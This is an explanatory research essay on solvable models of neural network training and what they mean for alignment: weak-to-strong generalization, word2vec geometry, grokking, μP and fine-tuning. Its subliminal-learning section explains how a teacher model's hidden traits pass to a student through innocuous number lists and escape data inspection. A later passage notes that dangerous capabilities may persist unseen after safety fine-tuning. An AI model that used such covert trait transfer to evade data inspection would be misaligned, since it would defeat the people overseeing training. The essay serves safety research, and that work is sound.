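Early stopping is only one way for a student to beat its teacher. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) solves models of three others. The first model uses ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights that keeps the fit from following noise in the labels. If the teacher's penalty was too small, a student with a suitable penalty can do better by filtering out some of the noise. If the teacher's penalty was already at its best value or higher, the student never does better than the teacher. In the second model, the student's penalty suits the task better than the teacher's, perhaps because of a better architecture, and the student can beat even a perfectly tuned teacher. In the third model, which is nonlinear, the student learns the easy part of a task from the teacher and already knows the hard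 part from earlier training.

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) combines a ridge penalty with a surplus of random features and finds that the student's error can shrink at a faster rate than the teacher's. Other theorists attribute the student's advantage to its features. If the student represents inputs differently from the teacher, it cannot fully reproduce noise along directions that only the teacher has.

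All of these models give the student some advantage in size, penalty, features or timing. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) removes all of these advantages. Its teacher and student are identical linear models trained to completion without any penalty, yet the student still outperforms the teacher if the number m of teacher-labelled examples lies in an intermediate range. With m examples, the student can only learn weights within an m-dimensional space, which may contain more of the teacher's signal than of its noise. The range is intermediate because the space leaves out the signal when m is too small and includes the noise when m is too large. When the student also has extra random features, the number of examples or the number of features, whichever is smaller, controls how much of the teacher's error reaches the student.

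Each of these calculations shows that a mechanism is enough for a student to outperform its teacher, but not that the mechanism was at work when GPT-4 outperformed its weak teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi show that none of the usual advantages is individually necessary, which makes it harder to infer the mechanism from the outcome. Observations of language models are also hard to interpret. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a study by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, as the bottleneck model predicts. But if a model sees each example only once, more examples also mean longer training, so the early-stopping explanation predicts the same decline. A better test would vary the number of examples and the length of training separately, and also vary the teacher's penalty.

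The models also leave out much of what made the original experiment interesting. Most of them freeze the student's features, but Burns and colleagues got substantially larger gains when they let the features change, as Moniri and Hassani point out. Burns and colleagues also hoped that a weak teacher would draw out knowledge the student already had. The random feature student has no such knowledge because it has no pretraining, and it beats the teacher by filtering the teacher's labels.

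Burns and colleagues list two ways in which even their own experiment differs from the future problem. First, their models' pretraining data contained a lot of human-level work, which may have made the right answers artificially easy to elicit. Superhuman knowledge might be harder to elicit. Second, a future model will probably represent human behaviour very well, so human errors may be easier for it to imitate than a small model's errors were for GPT-4.

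The second difference matters a great deal for the random feature model, where early stopping works because the teacher's errors are complicated. Under the formula for the student, training favours patterns with a large ψ, whether they are signal or error. If human supervisors consistently preferred confident-sounding answers, and this were a simple pattern for the student, the student would learn it early, and stopping sooner would not remove it.

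### Subliminal learning

The second alignment problem is that a student can learn traits from its teacher that are not visible in the training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. In a typical experiment, a language model given a preference for owls writes lists of numbers. Researchers discard any list that is not purely numerical and train a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy then names owls as its favourite animal much more often than before. If a harmful trait spread this way, inspecting the data would not reveal it.

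Cloud and colleagues supported their experiments with a theorem about a single training step. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀, and that the teacher takes one small gradient step on some loss, which brings it to θ_T. The student then takes a small step towards matching the teacher's output on an arbitrary input x. If J is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights, and the student minimizes the squared difference, its weights change by

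Δθ = η J Jᵀ(θ_T − θ₀)

The component of this change along the teacher's step is proportional to |Jᵀ(θ_T − θ₀)|², which is never negative. To first order, the student therefore cannot move away from the teacher or raise the loss that the teacher lowered, even though x may have nothing to do with that loss. The argument requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. It does not determine how large the effect is, and real training takes many steps.

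*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, September 2026) gives a more detailed account. It analyses a small network, first used by Cloud and colleagues, that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Besides its ten digit outputs, the network has extra "ghost" outputs that share the same hidden layers. The teacher trains on digits, but its ghost outputs are not trained directly. The student learns only to match the teacher's ghost outputs on images of random noise, so it never sees a digit or a label.

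For one step each by teacher and student, Li and colleagues find that the student's digit outputs z change by

Δz ≈ −c M Mᵀ ∇ℓ, with M = W_z K W_hᵀ

The gradient ∇ℓ comes from the teacher's loss on digits, and c is a positive constant. W_z and W_h are the weights from the hidden layers to the digit outputs and the ghost outputs, respectively. K, a relative of the neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly training on a noise image changes the hidden features for a digit image.

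Like the square of a number, the product M Mᵀ is never negative, so it cannot reverse the direction of −∇ℓ, and the student either improves at recognizing digits or stays where it was. If the teacher and student start with different weights, the two factors no longer match and this guarantee no longer holds. The rank of M is at most the number of ghost outputs, so a few ghost outputs can transmit only a few directions of change. Since everything passes through K, the training inputs must also affect the features that digits use. Li and colleagues argue that random noise works well as training input because it excites the network in all directions.

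Their tests on a network with one hidden layer gave these accuracies on digits:

| Student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Same start, only the shared hidden layer trains | 73.1% |
| Different starting weights | 9.5% |
| Same start, only the ghost output weights train | 8.4% |
| No training | 8.4% |

Random guessing would give about 10%. Accuracy rose steeply as the number of ghost outputs grew from one to ten and levelled off at around 83%. Noise images worked better than real digits, and a constant image worked very badly.

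The first two predictions fit these results well, although researchers already knew that transfer requires shared starting weights. The explanation for noise inputs is less convincing. One would also expect K to be large when the training inputs are digits, so Li and colleagues have to add that real digits excite too narrow a range of directions. Over many steps the formula gains extra terms, which they treat as random error that averages out. They do find that the student's individual steps point weakly but persistently in the right direction.

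The account fits language models less closely. Li and colleagues gave a teacher a hidden preference for cats and trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights, on the teacher's number lists. The students named the cat as their favourite animal in 91.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% for students of an unbiased teacher. In a second test, the student matched the teacher's internal activity on only k of its 3,584 dimensions. The preference faded gradually as k shrank, without the sharp threshold that the small network had suggested, and two to five dimensions were enough for a rate of 50–63%. In a third test, the teacher's answers to prompts with random numbers, gibberish and medical questions produced preference rates of 90.8%, 63.1% and 34.3%, respectively. The theory predicts the low rate for medical questions but doesn't explain why numbers work so much better than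 gibberish.

The slightly earlier *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) provides some indirect support. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times stronger in the Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in Llama, whereas the noise should have weakened it if the number lists carried the preference through meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives. This suggests that teacher and student share accidental connections in their weights, which would explain why they need the same starting point. Zur and colleagues propose instead that certain number tokens become entangled with certain animals in the model's output layer, but Hadley and Gultepe report that Schrodi and colleagues found transfer without this entanglement.

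Hadley and Gultepe's experiments also include a case that the theory does not cover. They biased some teachers by adding a fixed vector to their internal activity and others with only a written instruction. Students of the first group reproduced the added vector internally. Students of the instructed teachers showed no such structure, yet the Llama students among them ended up naming the target animal almost every time. An instructed teacher has the same weights as the untrained student, so θ_T − θ₀ is zero, but both the one-step theorem and the kernel account start from that difference. Li and colleagues, in their argument for language models, likewise assume that the teacher acquired its preference through earlier training.

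## Whether the results carry over to large models

A result from a solvable model transfers if it also holds in realistic networks. The evidence for transfer ranges from a loose resemblance between the solvable model and realistic networks to numerical predictions of how those networks behave. Most of this evidence comes from networks far smaller than today's language models.

### One explanation for four phenomena

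Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim in *Position*. They want theorists to explore linear networks fully before adding nonlinear operations. They trace emergence, neural collapse, grokking and the split between lazy and rich training to feedback between layers, in which the size of each layer's weights sets how fast the other layer's weights change.

Emergence is a sudden improvement at some task as a language model grows or trains on more data. Nam and colleagues describe a model that learns many skills, each along its own S-shaped curve, with the most common skills first. Once fitted to the first skill, it closely predicted when a two-layer ReLU network would learn the others. Each skill was a parity task, which meant telling whether a few relevant positions in a string contain an even number of ones. Finding those positions is the hard part, but the solvable model gets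 each skill ready-made as an input, so it explains when a network learns each skill but not how the network discovers it.

Image classifiers undergo neural collapse late in training. The last hidden layer maps all images of a class to nearly the same point, and the points for different classes are equally far apart. In a linear network with small starting weights, the conservation law keeps the two layers matched, so the hidden features end up with only as many dimensions as there are classes. Simon and colleagues cite a different derivation, from a common classification loss and a small penalty on large weights. Since either mechanism can produce collapse, observing it in a real network does not show which one caused it.

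Grokking offers a better test. A network that groks first fits its training data perfectly but does badly on new data, and only much later does well on new data too. The proposed explanation is that the network starts in the lazy regime, where it memorizes the data using its initial features, then slowly enters the rich regime and learns features that suit the task.

How lazy a network is depends on the size of its starting weights relative to the target. For one mode with starting weights a = 1 and b = 0, the learning speed is proportional to a² + b², which equals √(1 + 4u²) when the network has learned an amount u. With a target strength of 0.1, this factor rises only from 1 to 1.02 during training, so learning is almost linear, whereas with a target strength of 10 it rises to 20.

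The explanation therefore predicts that shrinking a network's output, so that the weights must change more during training, should remove the delay. Nam and colleagues report that Kumar and colleagues made this change in 2024, and that the delay disappeared in a two-layer network trained on handwritten digits and in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance because the theory correctly predicted the effect of a change. But both networks were tiny, and a linear network cannot represent modular addition, so the linear model accounts for the delay but not for the solution that the transformer eventually found.

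### Word vectors calculated from Wikipedia

The best quantitative match between theory and experiment on real data is for word2vec, a 2013 algorithm that gives each word a vector, or list of numbers. Words that often occur near each other get vectors with a large inner product. The vectors can also complete analogies. For example, the vector for king, minus the one for man, plus the one for woman, is close to the vector for queen.

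Word2vec is already a two-layer linear network, but its loss contains logarithms and exponentials that make the training hard to solve. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced the loss with its Taylor expansion up to fourth order in the weights. They also used the same vectors in both layers and weighted the word pairs so that errors on each pair count equally. Up to constants, the loss is then the squared difference between WWᵀ and M, where W is the table of word vectors and

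M_ij = 2(r − 1)/(r + 1), with r = P_ij/(P_i P_j)

Here r is how often words i and j occur together, relative to how often they would by chance. M is 0 if the two words occur together as often as expected by chance, 1 if they occur together three times as often as that, and −2 if they never occur together.

Training now follows the 2013 equations, with the eigenvectors of M as modes and their eigenvalues as strengths. The derivation works without whitened inputs or a special starting point, as long as the random starting weights are very small.

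Karkada and colleagues tested this on 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 numbers per vector. The table compares scores on a standard set of analogies.

| Source of the word vectors | Analogies completed |
|---|---|
| Training word2vec | 68.0% |
| Training the approximate model | 65.1% |
| Calculating the solution from M | 66.3% |
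| Calculating from log r, with negative values set to zero | 50.6% |
| Calculating from log r | 8.4% |

Theorists already knew that word2vec would reproduce log r if its vectors had enough dimensions. In practice they have too few, and log r is minus infinity for words that never appear together, so a least-squares fit to log r uses most of its capacity on rare pairs. M avoids this problem because it stays finite.

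The predicted learning curves also closely matched those of the approximate model, although the experiment used random batches of data and larger starting weights than the theory assumes. The strongest modes corresponded to biography, government and geography, but by about the hundredth mode the words had no obvious theme. In word2vec itself, the modes mixed slightly during training.

This is a real prediction of trained weights from text. But it mainly tests the approximate loss and provides little evidence about the more drastic step of removing nonlinear operations, because word2vec has none between its layers.

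Researchers had noticed that language models represent the months of the year as points on a circle. A follow-up paper, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026), derives this circle from M. How often two months occur together depends mostly on the interval between them, so January and March occur together about as often as June and August. The part of M that covers the months therefore stays about the same if every month is shifted by one. The eigenvectors of a matrix with this symmetry are waves around the year. The strongest two are a sine and a cosine that each complete one cycle per year, and together they trace a circle.

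The predicted circle of months matches word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models. In word embedding models, the circle remains even after every sentence in which two months appear together is deleted, because seasonal words such as "snow" carry the same information. The calculation has one adjustable parameter, for how quickly the association between months weakens as they get further apart, and it does not solve the training of a language model. The match suggests that some of the geometry inside large models comes from simple statistics of language that even a very small model can learn.

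The loss function is one difficulty in extending these calculations. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the 2013 mathematics to next-token prediction, the task used to train language models. The exact solution requires a squared-error loss, but developers typically use cross-entropy, which penalizes a model for giving the correct token a low probability. The choice of loss can matter a great deal. When the paper reweights the squared error, the model learns all modes simultaneously instead of in stages.

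### Simple statistics before complex ones

Linear networks learn strong modes first. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), Refinetti and colleagues proposed that, more generally, networks first learn simple statistics of their data, such as averages, then correlations between pairs of inputs, and later more complicated relationships.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested the idea on Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights and many saved checkpoints. They generated one artificial text that reproduces only the frequency of each token, and another in which each token depends only on the one before it. A model that has learned only these statistics should predict such text well.

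The models' loss reached its lowest point earlier on the first kind of text than on the second, in both cases between about 64 and 256 training steps. Both losses then rose until about step 1,000, as the models' predictions came to reflect the richer structure of real text. In the larger models, the losses later fell again, probably because these models had learned to infer the rules of an artificial text from the text itself.

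*A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to longer combinations of words, using copies of a Wikipedia dataset that preserve only relationships among limited numbers of tokens. A small transformer stopped improving on the copies with simple relationships after about 60 passes through the data, but kept improving on the more complex ones.

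Both experiments support the predicted order, but neither compares the learning times with a formula such as the 1/s rule for linear networks. Both also use a model's outputs to measure what it knows. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can be misleading early in training. A language model's last layer, the readout, converts its internal state into a score for each token, and it has to be learned too. After 1,000 training steps, a Pythia model with a billion weights continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". When the same internal state was combined with the readout from the end of training, "are" scored higher than "is".

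Pythia's readout reorganizes between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training (roughly steps 500 to 1,600). Part of the rise in Belrose and colleagues' curves falls in this period, so it may partly reflect changes in the readout. Martin and colleagues had already found a reason for caution in a solvable model, a linear network, which can change a good deal internally while its loss stays flat.

*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) raises a rival explanation, that networks may learn frequent patterns first and that the frequent patterns in natural data happen to be simple. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to train models on data in which complex patterns are common and simple ones rare. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that controlled changes to training data would provide the strongest evidence, but that researchers seldom make them at realistic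 scales because of the cost. It cites one exception, an experiment on three models of 6.9 billion weights each, but that experiment tested whether filtering the data could remove hazardous biological knowledge.

### Learning rates that carry over from small models

Theory has also produced a method that developers can use, called maximal update parameterization (μP). The best learning rate usually changes with a network's width, and searching for it on a very large model is expensive. μP rescales the starting weights and learning rates so that developers can find good values on a small model and use them on a large one.

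A small linear network shows why this can work. Suppose it has p hidden neurons with weights aᵢ and bᵢ that all start at +1 or −1, and its output for an input of 1 is f = (1/Z) Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ. If the output is too low by e, a gradient step with learning rate η moves each weight up or down by ηe/Z and raises the output by about 2pηe/Z².

With Z = √p, the output changes by 2ηe at any width, but each weight moves by only ηe/√p, so a very wide network is lazy. With Z = p, the output changes by 2ηe/p, so the learning rate has to grow with the width. Setting η = η₀p makes the output change by 2η₀e and each weight by η₀e, whatever the width. The network then trains in the rich regime, and a value of η₀ that works with 100 neurons should also work with 10,000.

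μP extends this bookkeeping to all layers of a realistic network, where the right power of the width depends on the layer and the optimizer. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, the best learning rate for transformers trained on Wikipedia text fell as they became wider. Under μP it stayed nearly constant.

This is good evidence that theory done at infinite width can be useful for real models. It is weaker evidence for the usefulness of exact solutions, because μP doesn't involve solving the training dynamics. Simon and colleagues compare μP to the Reynolds number, which an engineer can use to predict whether the flow in a pipe will be turbulent but not where the water will go. The theory is also incomplete. Its proofs cover the limit of infinite width, but the width of a real network is much smaller than the size of its dataset, and the limit alone does not explain why the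 best learning rate converges so quickly as width grows. Later studies suggest that a few summary statistics of the network also converge quickly and largely determine the best learning rate.

### Where the theory falls short

Lazy-regime theory fails most clearly at predicting how much data a network needs. Suppose the inputs have 100 dimensions and the target is a cubic function of just one direction. A kernel that treats all directions alike has to distinguish the target from about 170,000 independent cubic patterns and needs a comparable number of examples. A network in the rich regime can first find the relevant direction and then learn a function of only one variable. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that such networks need fewer examples than kernel methods.

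Deep linear networks learn features but can represent only linear functions. Theorists have solved some special cases that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their parameters, each under its own assumptions. These include networks whose neurons square their inputs and simplified versions of attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different tokens.

The organisers of the 2025 hackathon warned participants against treating an analogy with physics as a universal law, and asked them when a toy model stops applying. Theorists can test this fairly well for the neural tangent kernel by measuring how much the kernel changes during training. They have no comparable test for when a deep linear network stops being a good guide to a nonlinear one.

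The linear approximation could matter most for alignment in fine-tuning, because much safety training is fine-tuning. If the weights barely move, the kernel equation from lazy training applies, with the pretrained weights as the starting point. Researchers could then calculate how each training example changes the model's answer to every other prompt. Simon and colleagues cite Malladi and colleagues (2023) and Ren and Sutherland (2025) as evidence for near-linear fine-tuning. They also point to practical methods that use the kernel to trace a model's outputs back to training examples.

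Researchers cannot yet assume that safety training in general is linear. The linear approximation gets worse as the weights move further from their starting values, so it is more plausible for a short round of fine-tuning than for long reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues obtained larger weak-to-strong gains when the student's features could change. The kernel account of subliminal learning fitted a small digit classifier better than it fitted a language model. Even where the approximation holds, the kernel depends on pretrained weights that no theory can yet predict, so researchers have to measure the kernel.

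Near-linear fine-tuning would make safety training easier to predict, but it would also leave a model's internal features mostly unchanged. A dangerous capability could then remain in the network after the model had stopped displaying it.

### Objections and replies

Many researchers doubt that this work will ever explain a large language model, and a common objection is that the solvable systems are too primitive. Simon and colleagues agree that explaining language models will take a long time, but argue that theories of individual components are useful before then, and give μP and better optimizers as examples. The reply is fair, but these examples come largely from limits and scaling arguments, so they do less to justify solving toy models exactly. The grokking experiment justifies exact solutions better, because there the toy model showed which setting to change.

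Another objection is that a theory of weights and gradients cannot describe a model's goals or character. Simon and colleagues largely accept this and leave such questions to interpretability and the direct study of behaviour, but they may concede too much. A low-level theory can sometimes predict that a trait will spread without identifying the trait. For example, the one-step theorem on subliminal learning applies to both a preference for owls and a harmful trait, and it doesn't require a description of either.

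Some critics think the field needs a theory of data. Simon and colleagues answer that it also needs a theory of how networks learn from data. The word2vec results partly support the critics, since nearly everything specific in the solution comes from M, a table of word statistics from Wikipedia. But researchers needed the mathematics of training to find out that M was the right table. Nobody knows which statistics would play the same role for language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites an experiment in which small transformers learned to use examples in their prompts only if the training data came in bursts and included many rare classes, so averages over a whole dataset are unlikely to be enough.

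Within alignment, the criticism is more about priorities. According to Simon and colleagues, mechanistic interpretability now has a pragmatic camp, which prefers targeted interventions, alongside its ambitious one. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the pragmatic side in 2025. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, makes a related "streetlight" argument about alignment as a whole. He says researchers choose problems they can make progress on over the problems that matter, like a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there.

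Solvable models are clearly open to this argument, since theorists choose them for being solvable. The hackathon's organisers tried to avoid the problem by starting from safety problems and leaving the choice of physics methods open. Nam and colleagues respond that nobody knows in advance how much a solvable model will explain. For example, researchers first took grokking for a peculiarity of arithmetic datasets, but a linear model turned out to explain the delay. This is a reasonable argument for trying simple models first, but a weaker one for staying with them on questions about deception or goals, where no solvable model has had comparable success.

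The last objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues replied in April 2026 that AI alone was unlikely to solve deep learning theory suddenly, and that breakthroughs were more likely to come from human experts working with it. That prediction already looks less certain, because by late 2026 AI had settled several well-known open problems in mathematics, and solving a well-specified toy model is a similar kind of task. But a theory of deep learning also requires good judgement about which experiments to run, and success with proofs is weaker evidence that AI has that judgement.

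Simon and colleagues also reply, more convincingly, that people who want to oversee AI systems need a theory they can understand themselves, whoever discovers it. If AI makes exact solutions easy to find, there will be many more solvable models, but evidence about which of them describe real networks will be scarce. A computer-checked proof guarantees only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, so experiments are still needed to show whether a language model satisfies them.
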